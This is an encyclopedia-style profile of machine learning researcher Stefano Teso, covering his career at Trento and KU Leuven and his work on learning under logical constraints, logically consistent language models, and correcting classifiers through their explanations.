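# Stefano Teso: career and work on interactive and concept-based machine learning

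## Career, posts and collaborators

Stefano Teso is a machine learning researcher at the University of Trento. Machine learning is the part of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. People who rely on such programs often cannot tell why they decide as they do and have few ways to correct them, and Teso works on this problem. His oldest line of research, learning under logical constraints, goes back to his doctorate. A second grew out of work with Kristian Kersting of TU Darmstadt. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) proposed explanatory interactive learning, in which a model shows its predictions and the reasons behind them, and a person corrects both. Since 2022 Teso has also published steadily on concept-based models, which first recognise properties that a person could name and then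 use those to reach a conclusion. By the end of 2025, his entry in dblp, the main bibliography of computer science (*Stefano Teso*), listed 16 journal articles and 48 conference and workshop papers, the earliest from 2010.

### Basic terms

Suppose a hospital wants software that sorts photographs of moles into harmless and dangerous ones. Such a program is called a classifier: it assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, called labels. To build one, the hospital collects training data, which are photographs that dermatologists have already labelled, and an algorithm adjusts the classifier until its answers agree with the doctors'. The hospital keeps some labelled photographs out of the training to use as test data. The share of these that the classifier gets right estimates how well it will do on new patients, provided the new photographs resemble the old ones.

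An image classifier is usually a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, that the training algorithm sets. Anyone with the file can read the weights, but doing so tells a doctor almost nothing, because no single weight stands for a reason such as "the border is ragged" and the effect of each depends on the others. Researchers call such a model a black box. Mapping which inputs fall on each side of the boundary between two labels does not help much either. Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020) point out in *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning* that for most classifiers this boundary is hard to visualise, let alone check.

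This matters because test scores can be misleading. If doctors lay a ruler beside the moles that worry them, most of the dangerous moles in the training data will appear with a ruler, and a classifier can do well by detecting rulers. The ruler is a confounder, meaning that it goes with the right label in the training data but has nothing to do with why the label is right. Test photographs from the same clinic contain the same rulers, so the score stays high, and the fault shows only when a clinic that doesn't use rulers runs the software. Teso and his co-authors describe such a model as "right for the wrong reasons".

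One way to catch the fault early is a local explanation, which shows which parts of an input drove one prediction. It might highlight a patch in a photograph or a few words in a document. Teso and Kersting obtain theirs with LIME, an existing tool that removes different parts of the input, records the classifier's output for each variant, and fits a simple weighted sum to those outputs. A positive weight means that the part's presence pushed the classifier towards the prediction. The explanation holds only for that input and ones close to it, and a classifier that relies on the mole in one photograph may rely on the ruler in the next.

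A constraint is a logical or numerical condition on a model's output. A hard constraint must always hold, while a soft one only rewards the model for meeting it. Teso (2019), in *Does Symbolic Knowledge Prevent Adversarial Fooling?*, works through a small example in which two images show handwritten digits from 1 to 4 and the program is given their sum, 5. This leaves four possible answers: 1 and 4, 2 and 3, 3 and 2, and 4 and 1. The network gives a probability of 0.9 to the first image being a 1 but is close to guessing on the second, with about 0.25 for each digit and slightly more for 4. The correct pair, 1 and 4, gets the product of the two probabilities, about 0.23. The constraint sets the probability of every pair that does not add up to 5 to zero and rescales the rest, which raises the probability of the correct pair to about 0.9.

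The constraint can also spread an error from one digit to the other, even though the constraint itself is true. If an attacker alters the first image imperceptibly, so that the network takes the 1 for a 2, the constrained program answers 2 and 3, again with a probability of about 0.9. Both digits are wrong, whereas the network without the constraint would have got the second one right. Teso calls the example a toy, and he ran no experiment on a real system.

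The digits in this example are also concepts, meaning properties of an input that a person can name and that the model uses to work out its final answer. For the moles, a concept could be a ragged border or uneven colouring. The network has to learn what each concept looks like, usually from examples where only the final answer is labelled. It can therefore take a reasoning shortcut, which *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) defines as fitting the labels as well as any model could while getting the concepts wrong.

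### From Trento to Leuven and back

Teso took his master's degree in computer science and his doctorate in information engineering at Trento, according to the University of Trento's staff page, *Stefano Teso*. He completed the doctorate in 2013 with a thesis on proteins, advised by Andrea Passerini. He then spent one year as a postdoctoral researcher at the Fondazione Bruno Kessler, a research institute in Trento, and one year at the university's computer science department, according to the speaker biography in the University of Trento's *Explainable Interactive Machine Learning*, the announcement of a talk he gave while he held a post in Leuven. The biography also lists a grant he won in 2014 from the Fondazione Caritro, a local charitable foundation, for work on learning and reasoning over tax and administrative records.

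The biography doesn't date the two postdoctoral years, and two years are too few to fill the time before he left Italy. *Coactive Critiquing* (2016), by Teso, Dragone and Passerini, concerns software that learns a user's wishes from the user's own improvements to its suggestions. It still lists his address as Trento in December 2016. *Constructive Preference Elicitation over Hybrid Combinatorial Spaces* (2017), by Dragone, Teso and Passerini, gives KU Leuven, in Belgium, on its first page in November 2017, so he moved between those dates. His address was still Leuven on the paper with Kersting in May 2018, and was Trento again on the paper about the digits in December 2019. He was therefore at Leuven for at least half a year and at most three years.

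In Leuven he was a postdoctoral fellow in the machine learning group and worked on SYNTH (Synthesising Inductive Data Models), Luc De Raedt's project on automating parts of data science, which the European Research Council funded from September 2016 to February 2022. *Synthesising Inductive Data Models*, the project's entry in the European Union's research results database, CORDIS, lists more than twenty papers that Teso wrote or co-wrote, on subjects ranging from drawing up staff rosters to completing half-filled spreadsheets. Several came out after his return to Italy, so the list does not show when he moved. At Trento he was partly funded by DELPhi ("DiscovEring Life Patterns"), a project of the Italian research ministry, which Popordanoska and colleagues acknowledge for his share of their July 2020 paper.

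Teso is now an assistant professor at both the Center for Mind/Brain Sciences (CIMeC), in nearby Rovereto, and the Department of Information Engineering and Computer Science.

| Dates | Post | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Until 2013 | Master's degree and doctorate, University of Trento | Learning from relational data about proteins |
| 2013 to at least December 2016 | Postdoctoral years at the Fondazione Bruno Kessler and the University of Trento (one year each; exact dates unknown) | Learning with constraints; learning users' preferences |
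| From between December 2016 and November 2017 until between May 2018 and December 2019 | Postdoctoral fellow, KU Leuven | Learning constraints from examples; explanatory interactive learning |
| Since December 2019 or earlier | University of Trento, now as assistant professor | Explanatory interactive learning; concept-based models |

### Collaborators

Teso's most frequent co-author is Passerini, a full professor in Trento's computer science department and head of its Structured Machine Learning group, according to his profile in 28DIGITAL's *Beyond the black box*. They published their first joint paper, on predicting protein structure, in 2010 and were still publishing together in 2025. Their work moved from biology to software that learns a user's preferences, and then to neuro-symbolic models, which combine a neural network with explicit logical knowledge. Passerini's group describes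 its methods as "designed to support, not replace, human decision-making", an aim that fits most of his work with Teso.

De Raedt is a full professor at KU Leuven and director of its institute for AI. According to ELLIIT's *Luc De Raedt*, he became known for his work on probabilistic programming, in which programs reason with uncertain facts, and inductive programming, in which a computer infers programs from examples. He has published with Teso since 2018, often with Mohit Kumar or Samuel Kolb as a co-author. Much of their joint work is about how to recover the unwritten rules behind an organisation's rosters or plans when it has many acceptable examples of them.

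Teso's work with Kersting also dates from 2018, beginning with CAIPI, an algorithm that turns a person's corrections of an explanation into extra training examples. In 2020 a larger team that included both men extended the idea to deep neural networks in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Teso and Antonio Vergari, of the University of Edinburgh, first published together in 2021, with Guy Van den Broeck of UCLA, on a family of models that keep difficult probability calculations manageable. In 2022 Teso and Vergari turned to network layers that build constraints into a model's output, and in 2023 to reasoning shortcuts. More recently, they have tried to make language models logically consistent, working with Diego Calanzone.

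Emanuele Marconato is Teso's main collaborator on concepts. dblp lists their joint papers from 2022 onwards, first on learning concepts that people can interpret and soon afterwards on reasoning shortcuts. Marconato is usually the first author and Teso often the last, which in machine learning tends to indicate a junior and a senior collaborator but doesn't prove that Teso supervised him.

### The research group and his views on trust

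At CIMeC, Teso is principal investigator of the Human-Aware Machine Intelligence group. According to its CIMeC page, the group aims for AI agents that "behave consistently with our interests, goals, abilities, and limitations". Abilities and limitations matter because people who check a model get tired, misread things and have limited time, so a method that assumes a perfect supervisor will disappoint. The group wants to build agents that adapt to their users by quickly taking in feedback such as explanations, knowledge, instructions and preferences. Intended uses include medical decisions and personal assistants. In a December 2025 preprint, Teso, Dario Pesenti, Alessandro Bogani and Katya Tentori study one such human limitation, order effects when people work with a model's explanations.

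He is also a member of ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, which lists symbolic machine learning, interactive learning and interpretability among his fields. In 2025 he wrote the report of Dagstuhl Seminar 25142 with Simone Stumpf and Elizabeth Daly. Dagstuhl is a German centre that hosts week-long meetings of computer scientists. This seminar covered how to evaluate explanations, particularly experiment designs that other researchers could reuse.

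Teso's published views concern trustworthiness, explanation and human control of models, rather than AI regulation or large-scale risk. On his staff page he writes that he wants to make models, "and neural networks in particular, trustworthy when applied to high-stakes settings" that involve people. His idea of trustworthiness is clearest in the 2018 paper. He and Kersting start from a psychological account in which trust in another person depends on how competent, benevolent and understandable that person seems, and on directability, the ability to step in quickly when something goes wrong. They set benevolence aside because it often makes no sense to attribute good or ill will to a machine. They propose that a user can judge a model's competence by watching it over time, understand it better through explanations, and direct it by teaching it what to do and what to believe.

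This leads to their complaint about active learning, the standard technique in which a program chooses which examples a person should label. The person labels example after example without learning what the program currently predicts or why. Showing the predictions would not be enough, because the program tends to choose examples on which it is unsure and likely to be wrong, while the predictions it gets right can depend on a confounder.

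Teso wants users to trust a model only as far as it deserves. The 2018 paper aims to encourage or discourage trust accordingly, and Popordanoska and colleagues require that the user be able to judge the model as objectively as possible, which rules out persuasive information that misrepresents its quality. They concede that this requirement is hard to formalise. Teso and Kersting also warn that a model's explanations can be arbitrarily bad early in training and may draw the user's attention to the wrong things, so they suggest showing explanations only after a number of initial rounds.

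## Learning under logical constraints

Teso's doctoral thesis, *Statistical Relational Learning for Proteomics* (2013), studies proteins using methods that learn from examples while also taking account of rules written in logic. Biologists know many such rules in advance, and a program that ignores them can give answers that contradict each other.

One chapter starts from three existing programs that predict where in the cell a protein ends up, which of its parts form disulfide bonds (chemical links that help hold a protein in shape), and which parts bind metal. Teso added a final step that adjusts all three sets of predictions together so that they violate a set of weighted biological rules as little as possible. He found that removing the contradictions could also make the individual predictions more accurate. Another chapter is about HIV, which escapes drugs by mutating quickly. A program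 learns rules that describe resistant viruses from mutations that cause resistance, generates new mutants that fit the rules, and keeps those that score highest on a weighted combination of them. The thesis reports promising results for two classes of drugs that block reverse transcriptase, the enzyme HIV uses to copy its genes.

### How a rule corrects a prediction

The thesis also describes a method for predicting which proteins bind to each other, at the level of whole proteins, domains and residues. Residues are the small units that form a protein's chain, and domains are larger parts formed by stretches of that chain. When two proteins bind, a domain of one binds to a domain of the other, and some residues in those domains touch. Saccà, Teso and colleagues published this work as a journal article, *Improved multi-level protein–protein interaction prediction with semantic-based regularization*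 (2014). They trained one classifier for each level, which scores each pair by its similarity to pairs that do or do not bind.

Suppose the protein classifier is 0.9 confident that two proteins bind, but no pair of their domains scores above 0.3. This conflicts with the rule that if two proteins bind, at least one pair of their domains must bind. The method gives the rule a value of 1 if the conclusion is at least as certain as the premise, and otherwise a value equal to the certainty of the conclusion, here 0.3. Training penalises low values, so the program has to raise the domain score or lower the protein score, whichever agrees better with the labelled examples. A second rule works in the other direction, from domains to proteins, and a similar pair of rules connects domains to residues.

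The article shows this with VPS25 and VPS36, two proteins that bind to each other. Without the rules, the predictions at the three levels were contradictory. With the rules, the protein and domain predictions were both correct, and the program identified one more pair of touching residues.

The table compares the method with an earlier one by Yip and colleagues, on their data. It gives the average results as the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a program ranks a random binding pair above a random non-binding one. Guessing scores 0.5.

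| Level | Binding pairs in the data | Yip and colleagues | Without rules | With all rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins | 3,201 | 0.724 | 0.808 | 0.821 |
| Domains | 422 | 0.673 | 0.605 | 0.956 |
| Residues | 2,000 | 0.722 | 0.591 | 0.797 |

Domains had the fewest labelled pairs and gained most, because the rules passed on information from the other two levels. The residue score also depended on the exact rule for bound domains. It was 0.676, below that of Yip and colleagues, when the rule required only one pair of touching residues, and rose to 0.797 when the rule required five, which is closer to real binding sites. The data contained as many non-binding pairs as binding ones, but almost all possible pairs in a cell are non-binding, so the method would probably produce many more false alarms in practice. Saccà and colleagues also describe the predictions as guaranteed to be consistent,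 which seems too strong because the rules enter the training as a penalty that other evidence can outweigh.

### Structured Learning Modulo Theories

In May 2014, Teso, Roberto Sebastiani and Passerini posted *Structured Learning Modulo Theories*, which presents a method for learning from a few examples how to design new objects, such as a layout or a recipe. Sebastiani, of the University of Trento, works on the kind of solver that the method needs. The paper was not part of the thesis, which is mostly about predicting facts about proteins.

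Designs mix yes-or-no choices with quantities, and ordinary logic handles quantities badly. A whole number stored in n bits can take 2ⁿ values, and a purely logical program needs a separate true-or-false state for each. Satisfiability modulo theories avoids this by allowing formulas that combine true-or-false variables with arithmetic, for example "the blocks touch if the right edge of one has the same position as the left edge of the other". Optimisation modulo theories looks for the solution of such a formula that minimises a given objective. The solver that Teso and his co-authors used, OptiMathSAT, can handle thousands of mixed variables.

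The method gives each candidate design y, for a given input x, a score w·ψ(x, y). Here ψ is a list of features, one for each soft constraint, and w is a list of weights. A true-or-false constraint contributes +1 if the design satisfies it and −1 if not. A numerical constraint contributes minus its cost. The score is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight, and the solver returns the best design that meets all the hard constraints:

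y* = argmax over y of w·ψ(x, y)

Training has to find weights that make the example designs win. For each example, the good design should outscore every other design by a margin at least as large as the difference Δ between them, which is the sum of the differences between their features. There can be infinitely many other designs, so the program works in rounds:

1. With the current weights, the solver finds the design that breaks the margin condition by the most.
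2. The program adds the condition for that design to its list.
3. It computes the smallest weights that meet all the conditions on the list, with a charge for any shortfall.

It stops when no design breaks its condition by more than a small tolerance. The same solver therefore finds both the best design and the worst violation.

To illustrate the rounds with an invented example, suppose a program designs a cupboard, which may have a door and can be between 0.5 and 2 metres tall. A hard constraint requires a cupboard with a door to be at least 1.5 metres tall. The soft constraints are to have a door and to be low, so ψ is (1, −height) with a door and (−1, −height) without one. The only training example has a door and is 1.5 metres tall, and the penalty for a shortfall is high enough to rule out any shortfall.

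All weights start at zero, so the solver picks a design 0.5 metres tall with no door, the one that differs most from the example. The smallest weights that put the example 3 points ahead of this design are 1.2 for the door and −0.6 for lowness. The negative weight gives taller designs higher scores, so a 2-metre cupboard with a door now scores highest. In the next round the solver finds this cupboard, the program adds its condition, and the weights become 2 for the door and 1 for lowness. No design breaks its condition any more, and the example has the highest score.

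| Design | ψ | Δ from the example | Score with w = (1.2, −0.6) | Score with w = (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door, 1.5 m (the example) | (1, −1.5) | 0 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| No door, 0.5 m | (−1, −0.5) | 3 | −0.9 | −2.5 |
| Door, 2 m | (1, −2) | 0.5 | 2.4 | 0 |

In the first of two experiments, Teso and colleagues taught the program to build six kinds of staircase out of rectangles. They gave it features such as the height and width of steps and the amount of material, but no definition of a staircase. After training on two staircases, of two and three blocks, it sometimes made mistakes when building ten-block staircases. After training on four staircases of up to five blocks, it always built ten-block staircases perfectly. The researchers also tried Church, a general language for probabilistic programs, on the much easier task of placing two blocks to form a step. They stopped it after 24 hours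 without a result.

In the second experiment, the program redrew handwritten letters from A to E as connected straight lines. It learned each letter from two to five images of 12 by 12 pixels and then drew ten new ones. For all five letters, its drawings were closer to human ones after five examples than after two. It had the most trouble with A and B, which need seven and nine lines.

Solving was slow even at this size. Teso and his co-authors stopped each search for the worst violation after two minutes, and most searches in the letter experiment hit that limit and returned an approximate answer. With the limit, training took only minutes. Even an approximate answer obeys the hard constraints, so the condition it adds to the list is valid. They also turned some of the learned preferences into hard constraints to speed up the drawing. The arithmetic has to be linear, which rules out constraints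 on areas or straight-line distances, and the method returns a best design but no probabilities. They compared the method only with Church, so the experiments show that it works on small problems but not how it ranks against other alternatives.

### Learning wishes and rules

The examples can also come from a person using the program. In *Learning Modulo Theories*, Passerini (2016) presents the framework as a way both to learn from finished designs and to find out what a decision maker wants. Teso and his co-authors call the second use constructive preference elicitation because the program builds new options instead of choosing from a catalogue.

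In coactive critiquing, which they published at a conference in 2017, the user might improve a proposed trip to New York by replacing Central Park with a museum. The program then adds the features of the improved trip to its weights and subtracts those of its own proposal. This fails if the user cares about something missing from the features, so after each round the program checks whether any weights could rank all the user's improvements above the original proposals. If none can, it asks the user for a reason. An answer such as "I prefer indoor activities during winter" becomes a new feature, with a weight that starts at zero.

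Teso and colleagues proved an upper bound on how far the proposals fall short of the user's ideal on average. One term of the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds. Another depends on the user's mistakes and on the features still missing, so the guarantee is weaker when the critiques are poor. A user who makes mistakes could also trigger a question in every round. This did not happen in the experiments, but they used simulated users.

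In all this work, someone still has to write down the hard constraints. At Leuven, Teso and his colleagues tried to learn these as well. *Learning SMT(LRA) Constraints using SMT Solvers* (Kolb, Teso and colleagues, 2018) introduced INCAL, which learns a formula from examples of what is and isn't possible. In one illustration, a robot vacuum cleaner may go more than 15 metres from its base only in extended mode, and it needs more battery the farther away it is. INCAL would be given cases such as being 40.2 metres away in extended mode with 80% battery, which is possible, and 20.3 metres away in normal mode with 70% battery, which is impossible. It would have to recover both rules from such cases.

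INCAL turns the search for a formula into a satisfiability problem and tries simple formulas first. It fits a formula to a few examples, adds some of the examples that the formula gets wrong, and repeats until the formula fits them all. The method assumes that every label is correct, which suits machine readings better than human judgements, because a single wrong label can make the formula unnecessarily complicated or leave none that fits. Speed also limited INCAL. *Clustering-Guided SMT(LRA) Learning* (2020), from outside the group, reports a large gain in scalability with a negligible loss of accuracy.

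Organisations often have records of plans that worked but none of plans that would have failed. *Acquiring Integer Programs from Data* (Kumar, Teso and De Raedt, 2019) therefore introduces ARNOLD, a program that learns from working solutions alone. ARNOLD produces integer programs, the standard mathematical form for problems such as staff rostering, and it recovered models for several realistic benchmark problems. After Teso returned to Trento, Kumar, Kolb and colleagues (2021) studied learning from examples that are solutions only in a particular context, in *Learning Mixed-Integer Linear Programs from Contextual Examples*. For example, a roster may be good only until a nurse falls ill.

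### Neural networks that cannot break a rule

With Vergari, Teso returned to constraints known in advance and applied them to neural networks. A common approach is the semantic loss, a training penalty that grows as the network gives less probability to outputs that satisfy the constraint. As in the protein work, a penalty makes violations rarer but cannot rule them out after training.

Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, replace the last layer of the network instead. The new layer computes

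p(y | x) = q(y | x) · c(x, y) / Z(x)

where q is the probability that the network gives to output y, and c is 1 if y satisfies the constraint and 0 otherwise. Z is the sum of q·c over all outputs, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the same zeroing and rescaling as in Teso's example of the two digits, but a realistic task can have far too many permitted answers to list. The authors write q and c as circuits, which are networks of additions and multiplications with a structure that lets a computer obtain the exact sum without listing the outputs. The time needed grows with the product of the two circuits' sizes, so a complicated constraint can still be costly. Unlike the simplest output layers, q can also represent labels that tend to occur together.

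One test was to find the path with the lowest total weight across maps from the computer game Warcraft II, each divided into a 12 by 12 grid. An ordinary network produced a connected path for 56.9% of the maps, the semantic loss raised this to 61.2%, and the new layer produced one for every map. The layer found exactly the right path for 78.2% of the maps, compared with 59.4% with the semantic loss and 55.0% for the ordinary network. Its other paths were valid and usually close to the right one in total weight. On twelve datasets with hierarchies of labels, where for instance every cat must also be an animal, the layer beat a strong specialised method on exact matches in eleven and roughly equalled it in the other.

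### Logically consistent language models

Language models also give contradictory answers. Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model, answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not one. *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2025) uses the semantic loss to train a model to avoid such contradictions.

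They ask the model about each fact in a rule and measure the probability that it answers yes. An example is the rule that if a daffodil is a flower, it is mortal. The answers break this rule only if they are yes to "flower" and no to "mortal". If the probability of yes is 0.9 for "flower" and 0.4 for "mortal", the rule holds with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.46. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, which is the negative logarithm of this probability.

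Raising the probability of "mortal" to 0.8 brings the probability that the rule holds to 0.82, but so does lowering the probability of "flower" to 0.3. The second change makes the model consistent with the rule but wrong about the premise. The paper therefore also uses a version of the rule that fixes the premise to its known truth value.

Their first experiment used Macaw-Large, a question-answering model with 770 million parameters, and BeliefBank, a collection of simple facts and rules. The training facts covered 7 kinds of thing and the test facts 85. They mainly compared their method with ConCoRD, which uses an external solver to change conflicting answers without changing the model. The answers of the model trained with their method satisfied 99% of the rules whose premise it labelled true, compared with 91% for ConCoRD and 83% for the original model. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same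 facts did badly because about 90% of them were false, and the model learned to answer "false" to nearly everything. But with 75% of a larger set of facts, ordinary fine-tuning was just as consistent, so the method's advantage lies in cases where facts are scarce.

A second experiment compared versions of Llama 2. In the table, "Facts" is an accuracy measure (F1) that takes into account both true statements the model missed and false statements it accepted as true. The average also includes three further consistency scores.

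| Model | Facts | Negation | Implication | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, no further training | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 7B, prompted to reason step by step | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| 70B, no further training | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| 7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.35 |
| 7B, semantic loss, implication only | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| 7B, semantic loss, both kinds of rule | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

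Trained on both kinds of rule, the small model was more consistent on average than one ten times its size. But a model trained only on implications almost always contradicted itself on negations, so users have to know in advance which kinds of consistency they need. Perplexity, the paper's measure of fluency (lower is better), rose from 52.3 to 62.2 for the model trained on both kinds of rule, though Calanzone and colleagues conclude that the training doesn't harm fluency.

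A model can also be consistent without being accurate. The model with ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.76 on implication but only 0.21 on facts, and a model that rejected every premise would never break an implication. The method depends on correct rules, and the authors warn that somebody could deliberately train a model on false ones. Unlike the probabilistic layer, the method guarantees nothing about any particular answer, and the authors leave stronger guarantees to future work. They also mention the risk of reasoning shortcuts, in which a model obeys correct rules but attaches the wrong meaning to the concepts in them.

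## Correcting a model through its explanations

A logical constraint helps only if someone can state it before training. For example, nobody would write a rule telling a classifier to ignore rulers in photographs of moles until they knew it relied on them. Explanatory interactive learning (XIL) lets a person find such faults while the model is still learning and correct them immediately. Teso and Kersting proposed it in 2018 to address a shortcoming of active learning, in which people are asked for labels but don't see the model's predictions or the reasons for them.

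In 2015 Todd Kulesza and colleagues presented explanatory debugging, which let laypeople adapt a spam filter by correcting its explanations but worked only with simple models. In 2017 Andrew Ross, Michael Hughes and Finale Doshi-Velez trained neural networks with a penalty for relying on inputs that a person had marked as irrelevant, but the penalty works only for models whose output changes smoothly with the input. Teso and Kersting built on this work in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (2019). They wanted a method that would work with any classifier and any tool for local explanations.

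### How CAIPI works

Their algorithm, CAIPI, takes its name from the caipirinha, a drink made with limes, because it uses LIME. It starts with a few labelled examples and a large pool of unlabelled ones, and repeats five steps:

1. The program trains a classifier on the labelled examples.
2. It picks an unlabelled example from which it should learn a lot, usually one on which the classifier is unsure.
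3. It predicts the label, and LIME estimates which parts of the example drove the prediction.
4. The person looks at the example, the prediction and the explanation, and corrects them if necessary.
5. The program adds the example to the labelled set, along with new examples that it makes from the correction.

When LIME fits its weighted sum, altered copies closer to the original example count more. CAIPI limits the sum to a few parts so that a person can understand it. Because LIME alters the copies at random, two runs can explain the same prediction differently. Teso and Kersting therefore ran LIME ten times and kept the parts that came up most often.

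If the prediction and the explanation are both right, the person has nothing to correct. If the prediction is wrong, the person gives the right label, and CAIPI does not ask about the explanation. If the prediction is right for the wrong reasons, which ordinary active learning would count as a success, the person marks the parts of the explanation that should not matter. This doesn't require knowing all the right reasons. For each marked part, CAIPI makes one or more copies of the example, called counterexamples, changing that part and keeping the label. If the person marks the ruler beside a dangerous mole, the copies show something else in place of the ruler and still have the label "dangerous".

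### Why counterexamples work

An invented example with two features shows the effect. Suppose a classifier gives each mole the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, where a positive score means "dangerous". The feature x₁ is 1 for a ragged border and −1 for a smooth one, and x₂ is 1 if there is a ruler and −1 if not. A support vector machine, one of the classifiers that Teso and Kersting used, uses the smallest weights that give every dangerous mole a score of at least 1 and every harmless one a score of at most −1.

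The training data contain a dangerous mole with a ragged border and a ruler, (1, 1), and a harmless mole with neither, (−1, −1). The smallest weights are 0.5 for each feature, with b = 0. A ragged mole without a ruler then scores 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the classifier assigns it to neither class.

When the person marks the ruler, CAIPI adds the counterexample (1, −1) with the label "dangerous". Now two conditions apply to the ragged mole:

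w₁ + w₂ + b ≥ 1 (with the ruler)

w₁ − w₂ + b ≥ 1 (without it)

The smallest weights that meet these conditions and the one for the harmless mole are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, again with b = 0. Both versions of the ragged mole score exactly 1, and subtracting one score from the other gives 2w₂ = 0, so the ruler no longer affects the score.

Teso and Kersting make the same argument for linear classifiers in general, if a straight boundary can separate the two labels. Only counterexamples that score exactly at the limit affect the weights. For neural networks the argument is only an intuition, so the case for using CAIPI with them depends on experiments.

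### The first tests

In their experiments on learning, Teso and Kersting simulated the person with a program that marked every irrelevant part and never made a mistake. They acknowledge that real corrections may be incomplete or wrong, and suggest giving the counterexamples less weight when they are.

One test used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing in ten classes. The researchers added a 4-by-4-pixel patch to a corner of each picture. In the training pictures the shade of the patch depended on the label, but in the test pictures it was random. Without corrections, a neural network got 98% of the training pictures right but only 48% of the test pictures. One counterexample for each training picture raised the test accuracy to 82%, and three raised it to 85%, about the same as with the penalty of Ross and colleagues. The test shows that counterexamples can remove a confounder,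 but no person would correct the explanation for every picture in such a large collection, and the test doesn't show that a few rounds with a person would be enough.

Another test showed that the effect of corrections depends on the type of model. It used images of 5 by 5 coloured pixels that followed two rules, one about the four corners and one about three pixels in the top row. The rules always agreed, so only the corrections indicated which one to use. The corrections had little effect on an L2 support vector machine, the kind in the example above. This one compared 300 pairs of pixels instead of using two features, and L2 regularization tends to produce many small weights rather than a few large ones, so the model could keep using both rules. An L1 support vector machine, which sets many weights to exactly zero, moved clearly towards the rule indicated by the corrections.

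Teso and Kersting also gave 17 students a questionnaire about an imaginary program that was learning to classify tiny black-and-white images. The students watched three sessions that differed only in their explanations. In each session, the program's first three predictions were wrong and its last two were right. The table gives the number of students who answered yes.

| Explanations | Did it learn to classify correctly? | Did it learn the correct rule? | Would you like to test it further? |
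|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 6 | 14 |
| Correct from the fourth round | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Never settled on the correct rule | 5 | 2 | 7 |

The students lost confidence when they saw correct predictions made for the wrong reasons, as Teso and Kersting had hoped. But the sample was small, every student saw all three sessions and could compare them, and none of them corrected an explanation.

### Sugar beet leaves

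*Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer, Teso, Kersting and colleagues, 2020) applied XIL to a real scientific problem, recognising sugar beet leaves infected with Cercospora leaf spot, a fungal disease. The team laid discs of healthy and infected leaf on agar, a nutrient gel, and took 2,410 images with a hyperspectral camera, which records many wavelengths, including some invisible to people. A neural network reached an accuracy of 99%, averaged over the two classes, although only about half of the infected samples had visible spots.

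The team found this suspicious and used Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the image regions that influenced a network's prediction. For infected samples, the network was relying on the agar instead of the leaf. The agar reflected light differently under infected leaves.

A plant biologist looked at the explanations and decided that the background was always a wrong reason. The team turned this one decision into a mask for every image and retrained the network with a version of the penalty by Ross and colleagues:

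loss = prediction error + λ₁ · Σ (A · gradient)² + λ₂ · Σ (weight)²

A is 1 in the background and 0 on the leaf. The gradient measures how much a small change at one place would affect the network's prediction, so the middle term grows when the network relies on the background. The last term is a standard penalty on large weights. The researchers say they simulated the interaction. The expert's judgement was real, but she did not correct the images one at a time.

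| Test images | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperspectral, original background | 99% | 95% |
| Hyperspectral, background replaced by the average background | 81% | 87% |
| Hyperspectral, background replaced by the average of whole images | 50% | 82% |
| Ordinary colour, original background | 89% | 87% |

The fall from 99% to 95% is no surprise, because the original test images contain the same misleading clue. The researchers had no test images without it, so they replaced the backgrounds in two ways. With one of the replacements, the uncorrected network did no better than guessing. With both, the corrected network did better than the uncorrected one, but worse than it had on the original images. It may still have used the background a little, or the artificial backgrounds may themselves have caused errors.

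The team tried values of λ₁ from 0.1 to 1,000 on the network for ordinary colour images, but none made it reliably ignore the background. The corrected hyperspectral network mainly used wavelengths outside the visible range, which colour images lack. Correction can discourage a network from using irrelevant features, but the data must contain relevant ones it can use instead.

The same paper reports a larger trust study, with 106 people in three groups. Each group watched an imaginary program improve from 50% to 100% accuracy. One group saw no explanations, one saw explanations that settled on the correct rule, and one saw explanations that settled on a wrong rule. The group with wrong explanations trusted the program significantly less than either of the others, and its trust did not rise significantly even when every prediction was right. Correct explanations made no significant difference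 compared with none. The study therefore gives more support to the claim that explanations can discourage misplaced trust than to the claim that they build deserved trust.

*Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (2023) reports an experiment in which people rated a model's explanations while labelling examples for it. Their ratings differed between explanations of right and wrong predictions, both early and late in training, so real people's judgements contain information that a model could learn from.

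### Mistakes the model does not ask about

CAIPI explains only the examples it selects, usually those the classifier is unsure about. Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020) point out in *Machine Guides, Human Supervises* that it will therefore miss regions where the classifier is confident and wrong. They use the term "narrative bias" for the overly high opinion of the model that a user may form after seeing good predictions and sensible explanations round after round. In one of their simulations, the rare class formed 25 clusters, and after 140 queries an active learner was still querying the clusters it had already found.

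Their remedy, explanatory guided learning, has the person choose the examples. The program summarises the whole classifier as a short list of rules, usually between 5 and 30. One rule from a hepatitis dataset predicts death for patients aged 38.5 to 48.5 whose blood level of alkaline phosphatase is above 73. A doctor who sees that a rule is wrong supplies a case that contradicts it, and the program trains again.

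The method reached an average F1 score of 0.70 on the data with 25 clusters, compared with 0.55 for the better of two active learners. Its lead was much less consistent on ordinary datasets, and it did worse than all its competitors on a German credit-risk dataset. It also had the lowest narrative bias, but this result was almost guaranteed because the simulated supervisor was designed to look for mistakes. The supervisor could also compare the rules with the true labels, which a real expert would have to know or work out.

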